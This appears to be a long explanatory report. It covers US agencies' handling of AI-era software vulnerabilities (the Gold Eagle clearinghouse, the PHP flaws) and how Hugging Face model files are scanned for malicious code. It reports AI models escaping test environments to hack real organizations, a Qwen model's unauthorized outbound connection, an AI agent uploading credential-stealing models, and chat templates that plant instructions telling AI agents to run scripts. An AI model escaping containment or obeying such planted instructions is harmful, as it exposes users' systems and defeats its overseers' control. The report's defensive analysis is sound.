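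Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, told Cybersecurity Dive that a flood of AI-generated reports had overwhelmed them. Some of the reports were surprisingly accurate. The clearinghouse mainly filters out bad and duplicate reports, so maintainers may still be left with more valid ones than they can handle.

Industry had already started several projects by the time Gold Eagle appeared. The Linux Foundation's Akrites, which Anthropic and Microsoft support, coordinates the handling of flaws in open-source projects. Chainguard's Athena does similar work with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through a service called Lightwell. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, told Cybersecurity Dive that the organizers hoped to work together and expected to end up with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Having four or five coordinators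 could still recreate for maintainers some of the duplication that all of the organizers want to remove.

It is still unsettled who will pay for repairs. A senior official told CyberScoop that the administration would do everything it could to support open-source maintainers. Moussouris wants governments to fund maintainers directly and to require companies that profit from closed products to put a share of the money into the open-source code they use. Luta Security also suggests that governments consider making commercial vendors liable for insecure software. Gold Eagle cannot do any of these things because it is voluntary and Treasury has requested no specific funding for it.

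The coordinators also have a capacity problem. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacked the funding for enough analysts to run a program of this size, so reports might wait weeks or months for human review. The August software could shorten the initial sorting, but it can do little about the later stages, where an analyst may have to persuade a reporter and an exhausted maintainer to agree on a date.

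### The PHP emergency in October

An estimated 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). The researchers had reported the flaws privately, but word leaked before the patches were ready for everyone. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, amid fears that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

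By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of widespread attacks. The next day, CISA gave federal agencies until Thursday, October 29, to deal with the flaws. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*, reported that an attacker could use them to take over a government web server without a password, and that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

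Coordinated disclosure partly worked here. The maintainers released a patch before anyone reported mass exploitation, which they might not have managed if the researchers had published their findings immediately, but secrecy failed. CISA and its partners had warned in July that an embargo, the period when everyone involved keeps the flaw secret, is more likely to leak as more people take part. They added that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the same flaw independently.

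Those warnings also apply to Gold Eagle. It could bring in more engineers to fix a flaw and tell more operators to prepare, but each added person could leak the news. A clearinghouse might do better to tell very few people until a patch exists and then tell a great many at once. The administration does not appear to have said whether Gold Eagle had any role in the PHP response, so the episode is evidence about disclosure at this speed but provides little evidence of how well the clearinghouse performs.

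PHP is also a fairly favorable case because it is famous, its maintainers are easy to find, and news of its flaws reaches nearly everyone who runs a website. A small program for serving open models may have one maintainer and users who don't know that a product they bought contains it.

### Criticisms and the government's replies

The White House promised to receive and patch vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before". Critics think that is far beyond what one voluntary program can deliver. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that deconfliction "only works on the people inside the tent", and that researchers around the world will keep scanning what they like and writing to maintainers directly. Moussouris thinks the program could more realistically stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm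 Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in.

CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private and community efforts and does not replace them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. That claim is much more modest than the July announcement and easier to defend. Even some skeptics expect the program to help spread news of patches, since the government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting. It could also tell the operators of small utilities what to do when they cannot patch. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, similarly argued to GovCIO Media & Research that local governments and other small operators lack the resources to learn about these flaws alone.

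Several of these critics have related commercial interests. Lorenc's company runs a competing project, Stamos works for a security vendor, and Moussouris advises organizations on disclosure. But their objection about participation does not depend on these interests, because the order makes participation voluntary.

A second worry is theft. A central database of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker, who could break into one system instead of attacking a thousand projects. Recent government security failures add to this worry. Luta Security cites an incident in which CISA's keys to Amazon's cloud service sat in a public code repository for six months. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that members of the House Financial Services Committee questioned bank regulators about security on December 1, after the breach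 of a Treasury system. Treasury also runs the clearinghouse, though there is no public sign that the breach affected Gold Eagle.

Officials replied in July that they were building a way to distribute vulnerability reports without leaks. That addresses how reports are sent more than how they are stored, and officials have not said how long Gold Eagle keeps unpatched findings or who can search them. Deleting technical details soon after a patch comes out would limit the damage from a break-in, though analysts would have less to compare new reports against.

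The government might also want to keep a flaw secret and use it for spying. Agencies normally weigh that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. CISA exempts flaws that people report through its disclosure program from that process, which should reassure someone who submits one through VINCE. But CISA wrote the exemption before Gold Eagle existed, and Gold Eagle also finds flaws itself and has the Pentagon as a partner. Officials have not said publicly whether the exemption covers the flaws Gold Eagle finds.

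Legal exposure may be the most immediate problem for companies. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warns that a bank that reports a flaw in its own systems creates a record that a regulator or plaintiff could later use against it. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that the government had given few details about protection for companies that report flaws. He thought this could make companies most hesitant to report a flaw when it has no fix yet, which is also when a report would be most useful to a clearinghouse.

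The administration relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action when they share information about threats and defenses. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to check whether the law covers everything they would do through Gold Eagle and to consider contract terms where it might not. Congress had extended the law only through September 30, 2026. The administration asked for ten more years, and an official told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

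Published results could resolve some of these doubts, but the administration appears to have released none by early December 2026. It has given no count of reports received, duplicates removed, flaws confirmed or patches installed. Luta Security recommended in July that the government measure repair rates, time to patch and how often the same bugs return, before and after the program's start. If nobody recorded the earlier figures, later ones will be hard to interpret, because AI scanners and industry projects also affect them.

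### Does Gold Eagle accept flaws in a model?

The government has not published any statement that Gold Eagle accepts flaws in a model's weights or behavior. The order and the July announcement refer to vulnerabilities in software and networks. In August, CISA wrote of "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", which means reports about any product that AI helped to produce. Gold Eagle therefore clearly covers a vulnerability in an inference server, but probably not a backdoor in the weights that the server loads.

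CISA's older disclosure program has a wider scope. CISA lists artificial intelligence, open-source software and medical devices among the technologies the program covers. The law CISA cites defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. A lawyer could argue that a backdoored model fits that definition, at least when a product relies on the model to refuse dangerous requests or screen other people's input.

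A report about a model can also reach VINCE through Flaw Reporting for AI (FLARE-AI), a website where anyone can describe an AI flaw in a standard form and choose who receives it. Researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits built the site. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* lists VINCE as one of the destinations, along with model developers and hosting platforms. Specialists at the CERT Coordination Center and the Software Engineering Institute's AI incident team review the reports sent to VINCE, and can assign a CVE number and alert other companies whose products may share the weakness.

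That last step is especially useful for open models, since dozens of products can use the same base model. Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to the project quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, says a person who spots a problem in one model usually doesn't check other vendors for it. The university considers FLARE-AI well placed to join the federal reporting chain, which suggests it was not yet a formal part of Gold Eagle.

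If someone had found a backdoor in Composer 2 before its link to Kimi K2.5 came out, they would have entered "Composer 2" as the product name in the VINCE form, along with the version. Analysts would have contacted Anysphere, and only Anysphere could have told them that the weakness might have come from Moonshot's weights and might affect other companies' products too. If Moonshot had then published corrected weights, Anysphere would have had to repeat its own training on top of them, which usually takes far more work than installing a patch for an inference server.

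## Which agencies are in charge, and do they work together?

No single agency is in charge of security for open AI models. Treasury runs the clearinghouse for software flaws, CISA issues many of the public warnings, the NSA decides which models are unusually good at hacking, and the Commerce Department's CAISI tests models. The agencies cooperate on some projects, but they can mostly give orders only within the government, and most people who run open models are outside it.

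### What each agency can order

| Agency | What it can order | Whom it can only advise or ask | What it knows that the others need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Sanctions on foreign hackers; rules for national banks, through a bureau that supervises them | Software makers, AI developers and members of the clearinghouse | How a failure at one firm could spread through the financial system |
| CISA | Security measures on civilian agencies' systems | Companies, hospitals, utilities and states | Which flaws people report and which ones attackers use |
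| NSA | Security measures on classified and military systems | AI developers, through its AI Security Center | How foreign hackers work, and the results of classified tests |
| National Cyber Director | Nothing directly | Other agencies and the president | Where agencies' plans and budgets conflict |
| CAISI | Nothing | AI developers and users | How models behave in its tests |
| Rest of Commerce | Limits on exports and on some foreign technology | Most people who use published models | What companies export and which foreign suppliers they use |

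CISA's power is the easiest to see in practice. Federal agencies had to meet its October deadline for dealing with the PHP flaws, but private hospitals and online shops could ignore it.

CAISI needs developers' cooperation to test a model that isn't already public. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the administration's main body for testing models, with companies taking part voluntarily. The administration said it had agreed on a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but had not published the agreement by mid-October.

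The rest of the Commerce Department has stronger tools. In June, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Export controls suit closed models better because they generally do not cover technology its owner has already published. Commerce can also block some products from countries it considers adversaries, as it did in 2024 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could perhaps do the same to a product built on a Chinese model, but a ban on weights that anyone can copy for free would be much harder to enforce.

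The NSA's AI Security Center is the agency's point of contact with AI companies. The June memorandum on national security directs the NSA to work through the center on protecting data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing and technical support. The Office of the National Cyber Director is supposed to keep these efforts consistent, but it can only advise, and its director, Cairncross, left in November.

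### Why Treasury runs the clearinghouse

The choice of Treasury surprised people in the industry even before Trump signed the June order. Until then, CISA and NIST had usually taken the lead in reviewing serious vulnerabilities and warning companies about them. A tech industry source told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that it was unclear "why Treasury is involved and what is their substantive expertise in this area".

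The best case for Treasury's role is that a software flaw could cause a financial crisis, which Treasury would have to help manage. Many banks use the same software and the same few suppliers. If attackers used one flaw to stop payments at several banks, those banks' customers would go unpaid and might miss payments of their own. Treasury also already works with banks on cybersecurity. At the launch of Gold Eagle, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked mainly about protecting financial institutions, according to the White House. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Treasury's role suggests the administration sees the clearinghouse as a way to coordinate the response to "economic and systemic-risk" problems.

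That reasoning is weaker for hospitals and water utilities, which Treasury does not normally help with cybersecurity. ClearanceJobs also noted that the Pentagon and CISA will provide the operational capabilities, and that coordinating policy and fixing flaws happen at very different speeds.

Internal politics may have mattered too. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the order seems to reflect continuing disputes over which agencies will lead which work, and that these disputes could undermine it. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that Trump associates CISA with Chris Krebs, the former director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The claim comes from one unnamed source, but it would help explain why the White House gave the job to someone else.

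In practice, CISA still does much of the technical work, supplying the reporting platform, the sorting software and the disclosure rules. Treasury's leadership therefore matters most in deciding which flaws take priority. A program built around financial risk might give a lower rank to a flaw in an inference server that many hospitals but few banks use. Outsiders can't tell whether this happens, because the government has not published its ranking criteria.

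### CISA's losses and the White House task force

CISA has had to take on this work with far fewer people. Axios reported in May that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025. Trump's budget proposal for 2027 would cut up to $707 million more and as many as 766 full-time jobs, about a quarter of the remaining staff. CISA's acting director had told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for essential roles, less than half the number of jobs the proposal would cut.

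CISA also lost people who knew about AI. It never replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025, and it was not among the first agencies to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, wrote in June that the administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and that the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. One industry source told Axios that the cuts and doubts about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. That uncertainty could hurt a clearinghouse more than losing any particular tool, because companies that join voluntarily need to trust the people who receive their information.

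Some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts. The agency has also remained active since May, releasing the Gold Eagle software in August and issuing an order on PHP in October. But a small team could manage those tasks, whereas helping thousands of hospitals and utilities takes a lot of staff.

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, would lead the group, which would report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other members named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump wanted the group to work with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and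 operators of critical infrastructure.

Working with those operators is one of CISA's main jobs, but the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the project (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, it was still missing from public discussions of the group, and experts warned that the group could struggle to deal with infrastructure operators without its help (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA's staff may be contributing privately, so its public absence does not prove that the White House has excluded it. The Justice Department's role is clearer. In November, it formed its own AI task force to coordinate enforcement and act as its main link to the White House group (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

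Agencies have also cooperated without the task force. On October 16, CISA, the NSA and CAISI published voluntary joint guidance on keeping AI agents inside their test environments, after models from several companies had escaped and hacked real organizations. Johnson (2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance on the subject in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The agencies recommended outside audits and written policies for shutting down a test, and advised companies not to rely on AI alone to monitor other AI. The guidance is mainly for frontier developers, but anyone who runs an open model as an agent could use the advice on securing the host computer and the network around it.

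On October 13, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and the White House science adviser to urge a firmer approach. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked for standards from NIST, more money and expertise for CAISI, and independent testing at CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories, with qualified outside testers taking part. Most of the letter concerned powerful models that companies had failed to contain, which at that point were mainly closed.

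Their second letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on November 17, dealt more directly with open models. The senators asked the task force to bring in open-source developers and CISA, and to cover the risks of foreign models in new security standards. They cited a test by researchers at the AI company Cohere, who reported that a Qwen model had tried to connect to a server in China without authorization. The senators acknowledged that this did not establish deliberate malicious behavior. They also asked for a plan that would "assign agency responsibilities" and specify the powers and resources needed. The two senators, who follow the subject closely, evidently thought nobody had done this in the five months since the June order.

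On November 26, by contrast, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) called the modernization of federal systems part of a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort". The senators had asked for named responsibilities and measurable milestones, which would make that claim easier to check.

### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA helps protect American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Both jobs depend on finding software flaws, but a defender wants the vendor to fix a flaw quickly, while a spy can use it only until the target fixes it.

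The NSA has kept some software flaws secret and disclosed others. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the agency, including one that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Attackers soon used that flaw in WannaCry, an outbreak of malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. In January 2020, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and Microsoft released a patch.

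The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, to decide whether to disclose software flaws it discovers. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, which notifies the other agencies. They consider how many people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence or law enforcement. A board tries to agree on whether to disclose the flaw and votes if its members cannot agree. Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security have seats on the board alongside the intelligence agencies. Each year, the board must review any decision to keep a flaw secret.

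Whether this process applies to Gold Eagle probably depends on how the government learns of a flaw. A flaw that a researcher sends through the VINCE form should fall under CISA's exemption. A company's bulk submission would presumably be exempt too once it becomes a VINCE case, though CISA has not confirmed that. A flaw that government engineers find with their own AI scanner looks more like the kind the charter was written for. Neither the June order nor the July announcement mentions the process.

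The order instructs the clearinghouse to get flaws fixed, which would be hard to reconcile with keeping them for spying. But Trump also wrote, in the Federal Register version, that nothing in the order should "impair or otherwise affect" the legal authority of any agency, so the NSA could argue that its intelligence work continues as before. A short public statement that nobody will withhold flaws submitted to Gold Eagle would settle the matter for companies hesitating to join.

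Open weights could make the decision harder. An American company and a foreign ministry can run the same Qwen model. If the NSA found an input that made the model leak its users' data, it could warn the American company or exploit the ministry's copy. The main argument for disclosing a flaw in ordinary software is that the vendor will release a patch. There may be no quick fix for a flaw in model weights, so a public warning might help attackers before users had a safe replacement. It is also unclear whether a charter written for hardware and software covers the behavior of a model.

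### Legal protection for companies that share warnings

Gold Eagle relies on companies to report flaws, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits their legal risk when they do. The law was in force in early December only through a temporary extension that ran to December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

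Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the cyber information-sharing law through 2035. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) explains that they hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul would accept a long renewal only with a provision on speech.

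*Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the law has already lapsed a handful of times in two years. On December 8, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend it again, to March 19. A longer renewal may be easier in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul no longer leads the committee. Until then, a company's lawyers cannot promise that a report sent next spring will have the same protection as one sent today. The law makes sharing safer but does not require it.

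The information-sharing center proposed in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan would be a better place for warnings about models. Similar centers already exist for banks, hospitals and other industries. An AI center could handle reports that a model's weights contain a backdoor, which Gold Eagle probably does not accept. The June order created the clearinghouse but did not mention the center, leaving open whether the two would be connected.

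In July, Homeland Security introduced ANCHOR-CI, a process for working with infrastructure companies that replaces arrangements the administration had scrapped the year before. CyberScoop reports that the process lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing critical infrastructure sectors. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to join eventually. A site that hosts open models might be at least as useful a member, since one warning there could reach people using models from many developers.

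### How a warning would reach a hospital

In a hypothetical case, CAISI downloads a popular open-weight model and finds that a certain phrase makes it reveal any records it is processing. A private hospital uses a small vendor's tool, built on a derivative of that model, to summarize patients' notes.

CAISI would first have to tell CISA. Staff at the two agencies know each other because they just wrote guidance together, but the June order does not require CAISI to share its findings. If the NSA had found the problem in a classified test, the warning might stop even earlier, because the agencies do not have to tell the people running the model.

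CISA could then publish an advisory, but it would not have to. It could also order civilian agencies to stop using the model. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to obey, because the department is a civilian agency. A private hospital would only receive advice, even if it used the same tool on the same kind of records.

The hosting site could then remove the model or put a warning on its page, and a reputable site probably would. The June order doesn't require either step, and no other federal rule appears to. The site also doesn't have to contact everyone who has already downloaded the model, and it may have no way to do so. The developer could post a corrected version without knowing that the vendor exists.

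The vendor is the most important party in this process and the easiest to overlook. It has to see the advisory, recognize that its product uses the affected base model, and tell its customers. A careful hospital might have required such notices in its contract. If the tool counts as a medical device, federal law may also require the vendor to monitor and fix security flaws, but software that only summarizes notes often doesn't count as one.

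Federal health privacy rules require hospitals to assess and reduce risks to electronic patient records, so once the hospital received the warning, its managers could not legally ignore it. They might switch the tool off that afternoon. But CAISI, CISA, the hosting site and the vendor would all have to pass the warning on first, and any of them could keep quiet without clearly breaking a rule.

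## How are model files checked for malicious code?

Some model files can run code on the computer that loads them, and an attacker can use that code to steal passwords or take control of the machine. Hugging Face scans uploaded files with help from outside security companies. The scans catch many known attacks but also raise a large number of false alarms. US agencies recommend several checks on downloaded models, but no government-wide rule appears to require any particular one.

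### Why a model file can contain code

Weights are only numbers, but some of the formats developers store them in can also hold instructions. The most common of these is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle file as basically a stack of instructions, which Python follows in sequence to rebuild whatever the developer saved.

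Some of these instructions make Python look up a function by name and run it. Developers need this feature because a model can include complicated objects that only a function can rebuild. But an attacker can name a function that starts other programs. Hugging Face demonstrates this with a file that stores a single sentence. With a few added instructions, loading the file prints a taunting message and then returns the sentence as usual. Victims of a real attack might notice nothing, because the model could still work normally.

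Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by storing only the weights and no instructions to run. Hugging Face says the security firm Trail of Bits has audited it. But many developers still use pickle. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied repositories, the online folders that hold a model's files, with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, about 45 percent of them contained pickle files. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month.

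Most early conversions to safetensors were automatic. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) examined 418 changes that added safetensors files to repositories, and nearly 96 percent came from Hugging Face's conversion tool. The tool had to load the old file to convert it, and in 2024 researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use this to hijack the conversion service. Developers often leave the old pickle file in the repository after conversion, so users can still download it by mistake.

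Another approach is to keep pickle but limit the functions it can run. PyTorch, the main software for building models, now does this by default. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15 percent contained at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would not load. Some library developers turn the restriction off so that their models will load, which leaves users dependent on scanners.

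### Attacks through scripts, templates and libraries

Safetensors protects only the weights file. A repository can also include scripts, and its configuration file can make the loading software run them. On November 24, 2026, the security firm JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models on Hugging Face that used scripts to steal login details, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The first model imitated a version of Meta's Llama. Fourteen seconds after the upload, its code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's passwords. Five hours later, the same account posted a second model, which contained no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had reached a real victim.

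Chat templates, the small programs that arrange the user's messages and any hidden instructions into the text the model reads, create a different risk. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26 and found five malicious models in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, though one person can download a model several times.

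Two groups were behind the five models. One hid a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely inside two model files, then changed the chat templates so that the model would ask users to run a command that unpacked the program. The other wrote templates that responded to a certain phrase by inserting a fake instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. Neither group needed to alter the weights. Models in safetensors format also have chat templates, usually in a separate file, so switching to that format would not prevent the second attack. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled the five models by November 28.

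The programs that load models can also have flaws. In July 2026, researchers disclosed three in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models. A malicious repository could use them to run code on any machine that loaded it, despite a safeguard meant to block custom code (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*). A month earlier, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) described another flaw with a similar effect. These are a good fit for Gold Eagle because they are ordinary software vulnerabilities with patches and CVE numbers, whereas the remedy for a malicious upload is to delete it.

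### How Hugging Face scans uploads

Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository. The scan usually takes a few minutes and starts with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that looks for known malicious files. ClamAV catches much ordinary malware but not attacks that use pickle's own instructions.

Hugging Face uses a second scanner for pickle files, which reads a file without running it and lists the functions it would import. The repository's page shows this list and highlights anything suspicious. Hugging Face also displays results from outside scanners. Its *Third-party scanner* describes one from the security firm Protect AI that also covers some other formats, and JFrog supplies another.

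If a scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face warns users and advises the owner to remove it, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. The documentation does not mention blocking downloads, though the company disables some repositories after investigating. A file without a label may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Hugging Face calls its pickle check "not 100% foolproof" and says users are responsible for deciding whether a file is safe.

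The labels can also mislead. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labeled two malicious test models "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format. A label such as "not checked" would have been more accurate. The site shows the most severe result from any scanner, so adding scanners helps catch attacks but also causes more false alarms. It labeled some harmless models in another format "Unsafe".

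All of these scanners examine a file without loading it. A trial load tests the file more directly by opening the model on an isolated computer and watching what happens. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that does this. It loads the model, gives it made-up input and records its requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or connect to another computer. It then compares these records with 195 patterns of malicious behavior, such as reading a stored password and then sending data of about the same size over the network.

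ModelShield found a model on Hugging Face posted as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2. The weights should have been about 300 megabytes, but the file was about 10 kilobytes and contained a command that gave an attacker control of the computer. The model had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it. Ali and Case reported it to Hugging Face, which removed it within two days.

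Trial loading is slower than reading a file, but a large site could probably manage it. One copy of ModelShield can check about 4,900 models a day, so checking the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face would take one copy almost two years and a hundred copies about a week. However, the tests excluded files larger than five gigabytes, which would take more time and memory to check.

### How accurate are the scanners?

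Kellas and colleagues assembled 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle files to compare several tools. Ali and Case later tested more tools on the same files. The table combines the results of both studies. For the two restricted loaders, "caught" means the loader refused to open the file.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
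| ModelScan | Looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | Looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelAudit | Looks for dangerous functions and other known patterns | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| ModelTracer | Watches a trial load | 44 (52%) | 0 |
| ModelShield | Watches a trial load and a trial run | 47 (56%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows only functions on a fixed list | 84 (100%) | 95 (38%) |
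| PickleBall | Allows only functions that the model's library needs | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |

A list of dangerous functions is never complete, and some functions on it also have legitimate uses. ModelScan and PickleScan both flagged 16 harmless files because the files contained a function that ordinary models often use. A list of permitted functions stops every attack in this sample but also blocks many harmless models. Trial loading raised no false alarms in the sample, but it can detect only what the code does during the trial.

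ModelShield's 56 percent detection rate understates how well it works. Of the 37 malicious files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful (some just printed a message), and another nine needed software or an operating system that the test machines lacked. The file scanners also had an advantage, because earlier scanners had found 82 of the 84 malicious files. The sample therefore probably contains too few of the attacks that scanners tend to miss.

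Results on newer uploads support that suspicion. Between March 25 and May 5, 2026, Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face and confirmed 41 as malicious. PickleScan caught 56 percent of the 41, compared with 94 percent of the older sample. ModelScan caught 29 percent of the newer files and ModelAudit caught 93 percent. Another scanner, Fickling, caught 33 of the 41 but only 2 of the 84 older files, many of which it could not read. A single published detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how a scanner will perform on later uploads. The 41 files can't be used to judge ModelShield, because it found them.

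The same researchers ran the file scanners on 10,000 models and reviewed every alert by hand. Eight models were malicious, and ModelShield caught five of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading software before their code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. Ali and Case recommend using both methods, since each catches attacks that the other misses.

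### Why most alerts are false alarms

Malicious models are rare, so most of the models that even an accurate scanner flags will be harmless. As an invented example, suppose a site hosts 2 million models, 200 of which are malicious, and its scanner detects 95 percent of malicious models and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. The scanner would flag 190 malicious models and about 20,000 harmless ones.

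The scanner catches 190 of the 200 malicious models, leaving the other ten online. It also flags 1 percent of the other 1,999,800 models, or about 20,000 false alarms. The site's staff receive roughly 20,200 alerts, fewer than 1 percent of which are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, one person working full time would need more than a year and a half to review them all.

The real figures are similar. In the check of 10,000 models, the file scanners together flagged 565, of which only eight, or 1.4 percent, were malicious. Attacks may be more common than in the invented example, since Ali and Case found about 4 malicious models per 10,000 uploads, four times the invented rate. At that rate, 800 of the 2 million models would be malicious, and about 760 of some 20,750 alerts would be real, which is still less than 4 percent.

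Reducing false alarms therefore helps more than catching the last few attacks. JFrog says its scanner eliminates 96 percent of the false positives from other scanners on Hugging Face. Even if the vendor's figure held in the invented example, about 800 false alarms would remain alongside the 190 correct alarms.

Small tests can miss a false-alarm rate that matters on a large site. ModelTracer flagged none of the 252 harmless files in the laboratory sample, but when its developers ran it on many Hugging Face models, 84 percent of those it flagged were harmless, according to Ali and Case. These results are compatible because a tool that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless files would still have about an 8 percent chance of flagging none of the 252. On a site with millions of models, the same tool would raise tens of thousands of false alarms.

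A site could use trial loading to decide which alerts to review first. One copy of ModelShield could process the 20,200 alerts in about four days, and staff could start with the models that showed suspicious behavior when loaded. They shouldn't dismiss the rest, since the tool missed three of the eight malicious models in the real check.

Someone who wants one model has an easier task than the site because they can ignore the millions of others. They can choose a well-known publisher and download a safetensors version if there is one, but they still need to confirm that the file came from that publisher.

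### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets users check whether a model file has changed since its publisher signed it. The publisher calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file, and signs the hash with a private key that only the publisher holds. The user recalculates the hash and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature against it. If the check succeeds, the file is the one the keyholder signed.

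A valid signature doesn't show that the file is safe. The agent that published the credential-stealing models could have signed them with its own key, and the signatures would have been valid. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a signed change guarantees a file's origin but not its safety.

Signatures are most useful against impersonation. In October 2026, the firm Pluto Security found widespread impersonation of models on Hugging Face. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. According to the headline, people who thought they were running Qwen2 were mining cryptocurrency for someone else. A signature from Alibaba would have exposed the fake, but only to users who knew Alibaba's key and checked the signature.

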